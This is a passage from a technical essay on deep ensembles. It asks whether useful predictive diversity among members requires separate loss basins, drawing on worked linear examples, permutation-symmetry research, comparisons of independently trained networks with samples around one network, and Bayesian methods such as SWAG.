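and train it on the single point $x = (1, 0)$ with target $y = 1$. The loss is $(w_1 - 1)^2$, which does not depend on $w_2$. Every pair $(1, w_2)$ is therefore a global minimum, and together these minima form a straight valley with a flat floor. Gradient descent moves $w_1$ to 1 and leaves $w_2$ wherever it started.

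Suppose two members start with $w_2 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$. After training, they predict 2 and 0 for the new input $(1, 1)$. If the correct answer is 1, each member has a squared error of 1, but their average is correct. Any weighted average of their weights also fits the training data perfectly, so the loss barrier between them is zero and they are jointly connected. There is only one basin, so all of the variance lies within it and $\beta = 0$.

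The average prediction is exact only because the target is convenient, but averaging improves on the members' mean squared error whatever the target. If the target at $(1, 1)$ were 3, the members' squared errors would be 1 and 9, with a mean of 5, and the average prediction would have a squared error of 4. The improvement would again be 1, which is the ambiguity, although the ensemble would now do worse than its better member.

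With more weights, the valley has more dimensions. Let a linear model have more weights than training examples, let the rows of $X$ be the training inputs (none of them a combination of the others), and let $y$ hold the targets. Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization*, show that a member starting at $w_0$ and trained to convergence by gradient descent, with or without random batches, ends at

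$$w_\infty = X^{+}y + \Pi w_0.$$

Here $X^{+}y$ is the shortest weight vector that fits the data, and $\Pi$ removes the part of $w_0$ that lies in the span of the training inputs. As in the two-weight example, each gradient is a combination of training inputs, so training never moves the weights in a direction orthogonal to all of them. Every member therefore ends with the same $X^{+}y$ plus its own $\Pi w_0$.

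If the starting weights are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the trained members' predictions at an input $x$ is $\sigma^2\lVert \Pi x\rVert^2$, where $\Pi x$ is the part of $x$ outside the span of the training inputs. This variance is zero on the training inputs themselves. With 1,000 weights and 100 training examples, the valley has 900 dimensions. A test input pointing in a random direction would have on average 90% of its squared length outside the span, so training would leave on average 90% of the initial variance in the predictions there. Less would remain on real test inputs, because they resemble the training inputs.

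Linear classifiers complicate this picture somewhat, because their weights keep growing throughout training when they can separate the training data perfectly. In the two-class case that Wenger and colleagues analyse, the part of the weights determined by the data grows with the logarithm of training time, while the part left from initialization stays fixed. The members remain in one basin, but the initial part has less and less effect on their predicted classes.

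### Averaging weights and averaging predictions

In a linear model, averaging weights gives the same result as averaging predictions:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m^\top x = \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\Big)^{\!\top} x.$$

The two members above average to $(1, 0)$, which is in the same valley. The example refutes the claim that diversity requires different basins, but its ensemble is redundant because one linear model can do everything the ensemble does. Ordinary deep ensembles are very different. For example, averaging the weights of Lion and colleagues' CIFAR-10 members destroyed accuracy. Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network lie between these extremes, and averaging their weights often works well.

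People who average weights already assume that one basin can hold useful diversity. In slides on their work, Entezari and colleagues require the members of an ensemble built by weight averaging to be "functionally diverse solutions" and to lie in one basin. No ensemble could meet both requirements if diversity needed different basins.

### Very wide networks

Real networks have hidden layers, and their outputs are not linear in their weights. There is one limit in which they come close. When a network is extremely wide and its weights have a suitable scaling, each weight moves so little during training that the output is nearly linear in the change:

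$$f(x,\theta) \approx f(x,\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0).$$

This is called the kernel regime, after the neural tangent kernel $\Theta(x, x')$, which measures how far a training step on input $x'$ changes the output at $x$. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, use this theory to describe the members of an infinitely wide deep ensemble. Write $f_0$ for a member's function before training, $\mathcal X$ for the training inputs and $\mathcal Y$ for their targets. With squared error, the fully trained member is

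$$f_\infty(x) = \underbrace{\Theta(x,\mathcal X)\Theta(\mathcal X,\mathcal X)^{-1}\mathcal Y}_{\text{the same for every member}} + \underbrace{f_0(x) - \Theta(x,\mathcal X)\Theta(\mathcal X,\mathcal X)^{-1}f_0(\mathcal X)}_{\text{different for each member}}.$$

This has the same structure as the linear formula. The shared part comes from the data, and the rest is what remains of the member's random initial function after training corrects it at the training inputs. In the infinite-width limit, members' predictions still differ away from the training data.

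The formula explains diversity without reference to basins, but it does not show that the members share one. Each network is approximately linear around its own starting weights, and two independent starts have different gradients. To put the members in a shared basin, one would have to fix a single linear approximation and train it from several sets of starting weights. The argument for linear models would then apply exactly, with gradients in place of inputs, but to an ensemble of linearised networks rather than an ordinary deep ensemble.

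Measured barriers shrink with width in shallow networks. Entezari and colleagues measured barriers between independently trained networks without permuting them. With one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, the training barrier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, was only 0.017. For VGG-16, a deep network, it was 0.90. Adding layers raised the barrier quickly. So independent training does not always lead to clearly separate basins, but the MNIST result is weak evidence for diversity inside one basin, because the shallow networks misclassified only 1.6% of the test images and so could disagree on few of them. On CIFAR-10, where networks of the same design made far more errors, the barrier was 0.49.

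### How much accurate classifiers can disagree

Accuracy itself puts a ceiling on disagreement. If two classifiers choose different labels for an input, at least one of them must be wrong. With error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, their disagreement rate therefore satisfies

$$D \leq e_1 + e_2,$$

wherever their weights lie. The digit classifiers above could disagree on no more than 3.2% of the test images. Two members with the typical CIFAR-10 accuracy of 93% could disagree on at most 14%. It also follows that the disagreement-error ratio, which predicts how much an ensemble gains, can never exceed 2.

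The limit on disagreement is usually well above the rate observed in practice. The independently trained CIFAR-100 networks of Garipov and colleagues disagreed on 20.0% of test images. If each misclassified about 21.5% of the images, as their ordinary single network did, the limit would have been 43%, more than twice the disagreement observed between networks in separate basins.

More accurate networks also have a lower maximum disagreement rate. If members confined to a basin disagree less than independent ones but are also more accurate, comparing raw disagreement rates will overstate how much confinement reduces diversity.

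### The permutation conjecture

One could treat the permuted copies as a technicality and count basins as the same if reordering neurons can bring them together. Diversity might still require members to sit in basins that remain different under this count.

Entezari and colleagues conjectured that training finds hardly any such basins. In their informal statement, most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent belong to a set whose elements can be permuted so that no barrier remains on the line between any two of them. The formal version applies to sufficiently wide networks. Their proof covers only networks with one wide hidden layer at their random starting weights, before any training.

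The conjecture matters for ensembles because permuting a member does not change its predictions, and therefore does not change the ensemble's diversity, accuracy or calibration. If the members could each be permuted so that the whole ensemble was jointly connected, then every deep ensemble would have a counterpart in a single basin that made identical predictions. The claim that diversity requires different basins would then be false for deep ensembles.

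There are too many permutations to try them all. Ainsworth and colleagues count about $10^{3498}$ for a network with three layers of 512 neurons and $10^{55109}$ for ResNet50, a standard image classifier. They therefore match neurons by similarity. One of their methods records how strongly each neuron in both networks responds to the training data, then pairs the neurons whose responses agree best. Another compares only the weights, improving the pairing one layer at a time with the other layers fixed, until the pairing stops changing. This usually takes seconds or minutes. A third, much slower method searches for the permutation that gives the lowest loss at the midpoint.

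Ainsworth and colleagues used these methods to produce the first pair of independently trained residual networks with no loss barrier between them on CIFAR-10. This is the most direct counterexample to the claim that diversity requires different basins, because permuting one network's units removes the barrier without changing its predictions, so the pair remains as diverse as before.

It is less clear how far the result extends. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, matching lowered the barrier but did not remove it. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions by hand that no permutation can connect, so if the conjecture is true, it must depend on how training works and not on the architecture alone. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) reports that a notable barrier remained between convolutional networks after permutation. At large learning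 rates, training seemed to find "a genuinely diverse set of solutions", which roughly fits the view that diversity requires different basins.

Part of the remaining barrier may come from the averaging rather than from a real difference between the networks. *REPAIR* (Jordan et al., 2022) found that the neurons of an averaged deep network vary too little from input to input, a problem it calls variance collapse. Suppose that two matched neurons in the first layer have inputs with equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. The average of these inputs has only three quarters of that variance. If every layer lost a quarter, about 6% would be left after ten layers. *REPAIR* reduces the barrier by rescaling the neurons' inputs, but the rescaled network no longer lies on the straight line between the original two, so it does not show that they share a basin as defined here.

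Theoretical results also suggest that judging the conjecture at a single width can mislead. Zhan, Li and Wu, in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, studied networks with one hidden layer that learn to imitate a fixed network. As the width grows, the barrier that remains after permutation falls, rises and falls again, a pattern called double descent. Entezari and colleagues had seen a similar peak in barriers without permutation, at about the size where a network can just fit its training data. The variance between runs also peaks there in Adlam and Pennington's analysis.

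### From pairs to whole ensembles

Matching two networks does not show that all five members of an ensemble can be matched at once. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, distinguish two claims that earlier papers had conflated. Under weak connectivity, every pair of networks has some permutation that removes the barrier between them, but a network may need a different permutation for each partner. Under strong connectivity, each network has a single permutation that works with all the others at once. They argue that the existing experiments supported only the weak claim.

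They tested the strong claim with three networks, $A$, $B$ and $C$. They matched $A$ to $C$ and $B$ to $C$, then measured the barrier between the permuted $A$ and the permuted $B$. If one ordering per network were enough, that barrier should have vanished too. It shrank as the networks became wider, but stayed much higher than when they matched $A$ and $B$ directly. The strong claim remains open, because the matching methods find only approximate solutions and may have caused the failure. Even strong connectivity covers only pairs of networks, and joint connectivity would also require low loss in the space between all the members.

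Sharma and colleagues had more success with related networks. For two independent VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, a permutation found at the end of training cut the error barrier from around 70% to between 3% and 8%. The same permutation worked for the two networks' earlier checkpoints throughout training. It also worked for new networks branched from each original, provided they split off after about five epochs, the point from which branches of the same network began to end up linearly connected. One permutation can apparently bring a whole basin close to another, including networks that weren't used to find the permutation. The remaining barrier still matters under a strict definition of a basin.

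Matching every member to one chosen reference network makes the result depend on that choice. Crisostomi's C²M³ algorithm avoids a reference by moving all the networks into a shared space. It requires the permutations to be consistent, so that going from $A$ to $B$ to $C$ and back to $A$ returns every neuron to its original place. Lion and colleagues also tried to permute an entire deep ensemble into one basin in their experiments on single-basin ensembles.

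### Transformers and mixture-of-experts models

Newer architectures have additional symmetries, so permuting neurons may not be enough to align them. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, an attention layer compares parts of the input using two weight matrices whose effect depends only on their product. Multiplying one matrix by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse therefore leaves the output unchanged, as does reordering the attention heads, the parallel units that make these comparisons. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) reviews this research and concludes that linear connectivity typically fails between raw weights but often appears once the symmetries are taken into account. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus and colleagues (2025) used this wider set of transformations to find straight paths with low or zero barriers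 between independently trained vision transformers, and between small GPT-2-type language models.

A mixture-of-experts model contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a gate that sets the weight of each expert's output. Reordering the experts does not change the model's output if the gate is reordered in the same way. Adding the same amount to every expert's gate score also has no effect, because the weights depend only on the differences between scores. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* that, apart from special cases, the gate has no other symmetries. They also match experts between independently trained models and report linear connectivity for models that use all their experts on each input, models that select only a few, and models in which some experts are always active.

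These results extend the pairwise counterexamples to widely used kinds of model, but they do not yet show that a whole ensemble of such models can fit in one basin.

### Learned features and the multi-view theory

One objection to the linear examples is that deep networks, unlike linear models, learn their own features, and useful diversity may come from those features. If so, a valley in a linear model does little to explain why deep ensembles work.

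In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2020) take this objection seriously and argue that ensembles of deep networks work differently from ensembles in the kernel regime. Their explanation relies on what they call multi-view data, in which any one of several features can be enough to recognise an object. A picture of a car, for example, may show headlights, wheels and windows. In their mathematical model, each class has two features. Most images contain both, but a small fraction, $\mu$, contain only one.

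The random starting weights favour one of the two features, so the network learns that feature faster. Once it has, it classifies nearly all the two-feature training images correctly, and those images then do almost nothing to make it learn the other feature. The network memorises the remaining training images from their noise. It reaches perfect training accuracy but fails on about half of the one-feature test images, giving an error rate of about $\mu/2$. Another random start may favour the other feature, so averaging enough networks covers both features and removes nearly all of this error.

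As a rough estimate, suppose 20% of images have only one of their class's two features, and each network learns one of the two at random. A single network then errs on about 10% of all images. If one confident member is enough to outweigh the rest, an ensemble of five errs only when all five have missed the feature, which happens for one in 32 of the single-feature images, or about 0.6% of all images.

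This theory applies to a simplified network and idealised data, and real images may not divide so neatly into views. But unlike the linear examples, it explains gains that come from members learning different features, and it does so without relying on loss barriers.

One might still suspect that networks with different features must lie in different basins. A last example shows that they need not. Take a network with two hidden neurons,

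$$f(x) = v_1\max(0, a^\top x) + v_2\max(0, b^\top x),$$

and one training image that contains both features, $x = (1, 1)$, with target 1. Network $A$ uses the first feature and network $B$ the second. Both use their first neuron, with $v_1 = 1$, and all the weights of the second neuron are zero. In $A$, $a = (1, 0)$, and in $B$, $a = (0, 1)$. Everywhere on the line between them, the output for the training image is exactly 1. For a test image with only the first feature, $(1, 0)$, $A$ predicts 1 and $B$ predicts 0.

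Now swap the two neurons of $B$. Its predictions stay the same, but halfway along the line from $A$ the output for the training image falls to ½, which creates a barrier of ¼. Doing the same to a copy of $A$ gives all four combinations:

| Pair of networks | Loss barrier | Difference in prediction at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ and an exact copy of $A$ | 0 | 0 |
| $A$ and $A$ with its neurons swapped | ¼ | 0 |
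| $A$ and $B$ | 0 | 1 |
| $A$ and $B$ with its neurons swapped | ¼ | 1 |

In this network, the barrier depends on which neuron detects the feature, and the difference in predictions depends on which feature it detects. The example shows only what is possible, because the weights are set by hand and training on this one image would not favour either feature. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, the random initialization and early training determine which feature a network learns. Networks that branch from a shared parent network after that point would inherit its features.

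## Comparing independently trained networks with samples around one network

Small examples can show that loss barriers and predictive diversity don't always occur together, but not how often one occurs without the other in networks that people actually train. The belief that they go together rests largely on measurements that Fort and colleagues published in 2019 and revised in 2020. They wanted to explain why deep ensembles, whose members differ only in their random seeds, tend to beat methods with a stronger theoretical justification that estimate uncertainty by sampling weights around one trained network. They hypothesized that such sampling keeps producing nearly the same function, while each new random start leads to a different one.

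### Checkpoints from one run and networks from several

On CIFAR-10, Fort and colleagues trained a small convolutional network that reached 64% test accuracy, a medium one that reached 71% and a ResNet20 that reached 90%. They also trained a ResNet20 on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet, which has about a million images in 1,000 classes.

They began by saving copies of the small network, called checkpoints, at intervals along a single run. For each pair of checkpoints they computed the disagreement rate and the cosine similarity of the weights, which is 1 when two weight vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Checkpoints from one run resembled each other on both measures. The final networks of different runs had weights almost at right angles, and any two of them disagreed about as often as any other two. (Random vectors in a space of so many dimensions are nearly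 always close to perpendicular, so the starting weights alone would give the same angle.)

In a t-SNE plot, which places checkpoints with similar predictions near each other, checkpoints from three runs formed three separate groups. The plot preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, so the width of the gaps between groups means little. The disagreement rates also suggest that predictions differ more between runs than within them.

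### Four ways to sample around a trained network

Besides using checkpoints from a single run, Fort and colleagues took a finished network with weights $\theta_0$ and generated new networks around it by four methods.

The simplest picks a random direction $v$ in weight space and evaluates the networks $\theta_0 + tv$ for several step sizes $t$. Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of the network, and they repeated this with different proportions left on. The other two methods use the recent history of training. A diagonal Gaussian records the mean and standard deviation of each weight over the last training steps, then draws every weight independently from a normal distribution with those values. A low-rank Gaussian finds the $k$ directions $v_1,\dots,v_k$ in which the recent weights varied most and moves only along those:

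$$\theta = \mu + \sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i v_i,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the recent weights and the $z_i$ are random draws from a standard normal distribution. Both Gaussians can therefore reach only as far as the weights were still wandering when training ended.

On the t-SNE map, samples from all four methods stayed near the run they came from and never overlapped with another run. Some samples were far from $\theta_0$ in weight space but still made similar predictions, so distance between weights is a poor measure of predictive diversity.

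### The diversity-accuracy plane

Fort and colleagues plotted each sampled network by two numbers, its accuracy $a$ and its disagreement with the original, normalised by its error rate:

$$\frac{D(\theta_0,\theta)}{1-a}.$$

They call this plot the diversity-accuracy plane. A network is useful to an ensemble if it scores high on both axes.

Two idealised curves help in reading the plot. For the lower one, suppose that a sample is nothing but the original with noise added: each predicted label changes, with probability $p$, to another of the $K$ classes at random. The noise spoils right answers and occasionally repairs wrong ones, so accuracy falls from $a_0$ to

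$$a = a_0(1-p) + \frac{(1-a_0)\,p}{K-1}.$$

The disagreement rate is $p$ itself. Solving for it gives

$$D_{\text{lower}} = \frac{(K-1)(a_0-a)}{K a_0-1}.$$

For the upper curve, suppose that the new network's answers are independent of the original's, apart from both having the stated accuracy. They disagree when exactly one is right, and also when both are wrong and choose different wrong classes:

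$$D_{\text{upper}} = (1-a_0)\,a + (1-a)\,a_0 + (1-a_0)(1-a)\,\frac{K-2}{K-1}.$$

With ten classes and an original network that is 90% accurate, a noisy copy with 80% accuracy disagrees with the original on 11.3% of images, or 0.56 after normalisation. An independent network with 80% accuracy would disagree on 27.8%, or 1.39. The noisy copy scores 0.56 despite contributing nothing that the original lacked, so normalising does not fully correct for lost accuracy, and readers have to consider both axes together. The difference is much clearer at 90% accuracy, where the noisy copy must be identical to the original and scores 0, while an independent network would score 1.89.

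In the experiments, samples further from the original network disagreed with it more but were less accurate. On all three datasets, independently trained networks combined accuracy and diversity better than samples from any of the four sampling methods. The gap was wider for harder tasks and more powerful networks, which are the cases where people most want ensembles.

Even independently trained networks fell well below the upper curve. The CIFAR-100 networks of Garipov and colleagues disagreed on 20.0% of the test images, whereas the curve lies at about 38%, assuming the same error rate as before. Some images are hard for every network, even when the networks are trained separately.

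Fort and colleagues also fitted a curve to the samples around a CIFAR-100 ResNet20. They assumed that correct predictions change with probability $p_+$ and wrong ones with probability $p_- = p_+^{\,e}$, and the best fit had $e = 0.22$. At that value, when 10% of correct predictions change, about 60% of wrong ones do too. With 100 classes, a wrong prediction that changes at random nearly always becomes another wrong prediction. If the fitted model is roughly right, a good part of the disagreement between a trained network and the samples around it comes from one wrong prediction replacing another.

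### Divergence between members and the gain from combining methods

The plane compares each sample with one reference network, but an ensemble depends on how much its members differ from each other. Fort and colleagues therefore drew five networks by each method and measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence among their predictions. In one test, they trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. CIFAR-10 has no digit classes, so these images are unlike anything in training.

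| Source of the five networks | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Relative to independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 0.384 | 100% |
| Random directions | 0.155 | 40% |
| Checkpoints within one run | 0.153 | 40% |
| Low-rank Gaussian (five directions) | 0.087 | 23% |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.034 | 9% |

Independent runs were far more diverse than any samples drawn from a single run. On CIFAR-10 images corrupted by effects such as noise and blur, independent runs again had the highest divergence, by a larger margin than on clean images. Because no answer on SVHN is correct, the table measures diversity but not whether it would improve accuracy.

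The differences among the lower rows matter as much as the gap at the top. Random directions produced more than four times the divergence of the diagonal Gaussian, although both started from a finished network. If the surrounding basin fixed how much its networks could differ, the choice of sampler should matter much less. Each figure is better read as the divergence produced by one sampler, and so as a minimum for how much nearby networks can differ. This assumes that the samples share a basin, but Fort and colleagues compared only their weights and predictions and did not report whether loss barriers separate them.

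They then tested whether combining the two kinds of diversity helps more than either alone. With the medium network on CIFAR-10, they compared a single network, an average over ten samples around it, an ordinary ensemble, and an ensemble in which every member supplied ten samples. They rejected samples with a validation accuracy below 65%. Sampling around one network helped, independent training helped more, and sampling around each member of an ensemble helped further. The pattern was similar on ImageNet, where random directions worked best of the sampling methods they tried.

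The further gain from taking ten samples around each member is relevant to $\beta$, the share of run-to-run variance that lies between basins. It suggests that networks near one solution differ usefully but does not prove it, because some of the gain may come from finding a better centre for each member's predictions. Averaging the weights from the last few epochs also helped, even though it yields a single network with no diversity.

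### Curved paths, data order and cyclical sampling

Sampling around a network found little diversity, but predictions do change along the low-loss path that Fort and colleagues built between two trained networks. They took points on the straight line between the two and lowered the training loss from each point until it reached a low-loss region. Because the path bends, most of it need not share a basin with either end in the strict sense. Still, it connects networks with very different predictions, and it starts at the same kind of network whose nearby samples made almost identical predictions.

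Geometry helps explain why the samplers miss such routes. In a space of a million dimensions, a random step advances only about a thousandth of its length along any given direction. Nearly all of the step goes in other directions, and the loss usually rises before the predictions have changed much in a useful way.

Fort and colleagues also tested which part of the random seed makes independent runs differ by varying the starting weights and the order of the training examples separately. Both produced diversity. The starting weights produced more, and the effect of the order was larger at higher learning rates. With both fixed, runs on a graphics processor still did not give exactly the same predictions, but runs on Google's TPU chips did. The timing of a disturbance also seems to matter, as *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) links earlier and larger disturbances in training to greater differences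 between the resulting networks.

Fort and colleagues also tested cyclical stochastic-gradient MCMC, a method for sampling weights from a Bayesian probability distribution. It adds noise to training and periodically raises the learning rate to visit several modes in one run. They ran the published code for three cycles of 50 epochs with a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On both datasets, networks from different cycles were quite diverse in absolute terms, but significantly less so than independently trained networks. They suspect this is because the cycles share a starting point. Without barrier measurements, one cannot tell whether the network stayed in the first basin or moved to new ones but kept much of what it had learned. The second possibility would count against the idea that moving to a new basin creates diversity.

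All of these networks classify images, and new random starts may help much less on other tasks. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, studied networks that work on graphs, such as molecules or road maps, by repeatedly combining information from neighbouring points. Ensembles of five independently trained networks raised the probability assigned to the correct class by less than 1% over a single network, compared with roughly 20% in well-known image benchmarks. When the task was to predict a number, the typical gain was about 5%. The members' predictions were too similar, which Vieira and colleagues attribute to the repeated combining because it smooths out differences between neighbouring points regardless of the weights. They did not measure barriers, so these networks may or may not have been in separate basins,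 but separate training was clearly not enough to make them diverse.

### Ensembles interpolated between two networks

A more recent experiment did check for linear connectivity. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, split the CIFAR-10 training set into two halves with the same mix of classes. They copied one randomly initialised network and trained each copy on a different half. Large batches and small learning rates tended to keep the copies connected. For example, cutting the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 reduced the average barrier from 1.71 to 0.14 for a 22-layer residual network with a batch size of 1,024.

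The connected ensemble consisted of networks on the straight line between the two copies. The comparison ensembles consisted of networks that started from different random weights and trained on the same half of the data. Similarity was measured by how often two members gave the same wrong answer.

| Network | Same wrong answer, connected | Same wrong answer, separate starts | Ensemble accuracy, connected | Ensemble accuracy, separate starts |
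|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 22 layers | 0.197 | 0.105 | 72.18% | 78.16% |
| VGG, 11 layers | 0.196 | 0.112 | 72.94% | 78.02% |
| Simple network, one hidden layer | 0.245 | 0.185 | 52.43% | 53.8% |

For the two deeper designs, connected members shared wrong answers almost twice as often as members with separate starts, and their ensembles were 5 to 6 percentage points less accurate. Hepburn and colleagues also found that when two connected ResNets both misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong class about 81% of the time, compared with 56% for ResNets with separate starts.

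This looks like direct support for the claim that diversity requires different basins, but the two ensembles differ in more than their basins. The connected one contains the results of only two training runs, however many points on the line it uses. Every member of the other had a run of its own. Interpolation also dilutes the little diversity that two runs provide. Suppose a prediction changes steadily from $u$ at one end of the line to $v$ at the other. The variance between the two end networks is $(u-v)^2/4$, while the variance among many evenly spaced networks along the line is

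$$\int_0^1 \Big(\lambda-\tfrac12\Big)^2 (u-v)^2\,d\lambda = \frac{(u-v)^2}{12}.$$

An ensemble spread evenly along the line between two networks is then only a third as diverse, measured by variance, as those two networks alone. It would be less diverse than a set of separately trained networks even if basins had no effect on predictions.

The data split, by contrast, should have helped the connected ensemble, which drew on both halves of the training set while the other ensemble drew on only one. The connected ensemble still performed worse, so the split cannot explain the deficit. The number of training runs and the shared starting weights could explain it, and the experiment cannot separate their effects from that of the basin. A fairer test would train as many connected members as unconnected ones.

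The simple network was an exception, with its connected ensemble only 1.4 points behind despite the same handicap. Its linearly connected copies could have almost perpendicular weights. Hepburn and colleagues suggest that this low similarity may explain the smaller gap, although overfitting could also explain it. Because linearly connected copies can be this dissimilar, the perpendicular weights that Fort and colleagues found between independent runs do not by themselves indicate separate basins.

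### Limits of sampling around a finished network

In both studies, the search for diversity starts after training has ended. Such experiments can show that sampling near a finished solution yields little useful diversity, and the evidence for this is strong on image classifiers, covering several architectures, three datasets and four quite different samplers. Perturbing the weights of one trained classifier to build an ensemble will probably produce near-copies if the changes are small and worse networks if they are large.

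These comparisons cannot show that the basin holds no diverse solutions. When the two-weight model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is trained on the single point $(1, 0)$, $w_2$ never changes, so a Gaussian fitted to the last training steps gives it a standard deviation of zero. Every sample then has the same $w_2$ and, once $w_1$ has settled, makes the same prediction at $(1, 1)$. Yet the same straight valley contains the two members that predict 2 and 0 there. The sampler misses all of the basin's diversity because it varies only the weights that were still changing at the end of training.

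Lion and colleagues, who found strong ensembles within one basin, argue that the seemingly contradictory result of Fort and colleagues does not apply to the ensembles they built. Fort and colleagues started their samplers from a fully optimised network, whereas the members of Lion and colleagues' ensembles branch off much earlier, just after the point from which separate runs remain linearly connected. Lion and colleagues add that their best method, which trains members to imitate networks from other basins, is a better-informed search than random sampling, though it takes a lot of computation.

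The reply is valid but limited. Training has already determined which features a finished network relies on, while a partly trained network still has some of those features to learn, even if its basin is already fixed. Samples taken after training are therefore an extreme case of shared training history, and the barriers around the finished network may play no part in their poor results.

One can also avoid the finished network altogether. Wortsman, Horton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Neural Network Subspaces*, trained a whole line of networks in a single run. They started with two independent sets of random weights, $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$. For each batch of examples they picked a random point on the line between them,

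$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\omega_1 + \alpha\,\omega_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

computed the loss of that network, and used its gradient to update both ends, each in proportion to its share in the mixture. To keep the ends from becoming too similar, they added a penalty on the squared cosine similarity of $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$. They took this target from Fort and colleagues, who had found that independently trained networks have a cosine similarity of about zero.

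After training, the networks along the line were accurate, with the best near the middle. Averaging the predictions of two networks from opposite parts of the line was almost as accurate as averaging those of two independently trained networks, and took about as much compute as training one. Two networks on a straight line of low loss share a basin by the definition used here, so a basin can contain useful diversity that sampling around one network would probably miss. This result is for pairs, and larger ensembles may be harder to fit into one basin.

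Without the penalty, Wortsman and colleagues still got a line of networks, but combining the networks' predictions did not give high accuracy. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports a similar result for BatchEnsemble, an efficient method that trains several members together. The members share one set of weights, and each member only rescales the inputs and outputs of every layer. In a test with four members on handwritten digits, the members' weights had a cosine similarity close to 1, and their predictions almost never differed, even on images unlike the training data.

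## Bayesian sampling within and across basins

Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that deep ensembles succeed because they cover several peaks of a probability distribution over weights, while common Bayesian approximations cover only the peak around one network.

### The multi-peak account

Ordinary training settles on one set of weights, although many others would fit the data about as well. A Bayesian keeps them all. The starting point is a prior $p(\theta)$, a probability distribution over weights chosen before seeing any data. The training data $\mathcal D$ turn the prior into the posterior, which is the probability of each set of weights given the data:

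$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal D) \propto p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta).$$

A prediction then averages over all possible weights in proportion to their posterior probability:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D) = \int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)\,d\theta.$$

When the loss includes a penalty on large weights that represents the prior, its minima are peaks of the posterior. Bayesian prediction integrates over the posterior, which nobody can do exactly for a large network. Ordinary training in effect replaces the posterior with a single point, and a deep ensemble replaces it with $M$ equally weighted points.

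Wilson and Izmailov reason that a second set of weights adds little to the average if it makes the same predictions as the first. In their schematic drawing, predictions change a great deal between basins but hardly at all within one, so a sample from a new basin adds more than another from the same basin. They checked this on a small regression problem with one input, where they could compute the Bayesian prediction almost exactly. An ensemble of 50 networks came close to that prediction. They also tested variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior, in this case around one peak. It was far too confident between clusters of data, and drawing more samples from it hardly helped.

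This comparison changes two things at once, because the variational method covered one peak and also treated every weight as independent of the others, so it could not follow a long, curved valley of low loss. Wilson and Izmailov themselves write that large connected regions of low loss contain diverse, accurate networks. Their argument about averaging requires only that members compute different functions, while the drawing relies on the further assumption that different functions require different basins.

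### Adding local samples to each member

If nearby weights add nothing to an ensemble, sampling around each member should not help. Two approximations make this practical to test. The Laplace approximation centers a Gaussian on a trained network's weights, making it wider in directions where the loss is flatter. SWAG, introduced in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019), fits a Gaussian to the weights that gradient descent passes through late in training, much like the Gaussian samplers of Fort and colleagues.

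Wilson and Izmailov's MultiSWAG combines SWAG with deep ensembles. It fits a separate Gaussian around each of several independently trained networks and draws 20 networks from each Gaussian. MultiSWAG clearly beat deep ensembles on CIFAR-10 images heavily corrupted by noise, blur and other distortions. On lightly corrupted images, its advantage appeared mainly in small ensembles. A variant that used only the centre of each Gaussian also beat deep ensembles, so some of the improvement came from better individual members rather than from diversity among the networks sampled around each centre.

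Later tests on larger ensembles were less favourable. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) trained 30 networks from different random starts for each of five tasks: three in image classification, one in sentence sentiment and one in predicting a molecular property. They fitted SWAG, a last-layer Laplace approximation and a more flexible version of that Laplace approximation to every network. For ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 members, they drew 30 random combinations of networks and used 200 samples in total, split evenly among the members.

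The table gives the cross-entropy loss on CIFAR-100 test images (lower is better). "Averaged weights" means that each ensemble member is a single network whose weights are the average of those SWAG collects.

| Members | Plain | Averaged weights | SWAG samples | Last-layer Laplace samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.022 | 1.002 | 0.960 | 0.997 |
| 2 | 0.885 | 0.876 | 0.863 | 0.884 |
| 5 | 0.799 | 0.796 | 0.802 | 0.813 |
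| 10 | 0.770 | 0.768 | 0.782 | 0.792 |
| 20 | 0.755 | 0.754 | 0.772 | 0.779 |

Sampling around a single network with SWAG lowered the loss by 0.062, less than half the reduction from adding a second independent network. With five or more members, plain ensembles had a lower loss than SWAG. Plain ensembles also had the best average rank across all five tasks at 10 and 20 members, although SWAG remained slightly better on the molecule task. Averaging weights worked even better on that task, so SWAG's advantage there may not have come from sampling.

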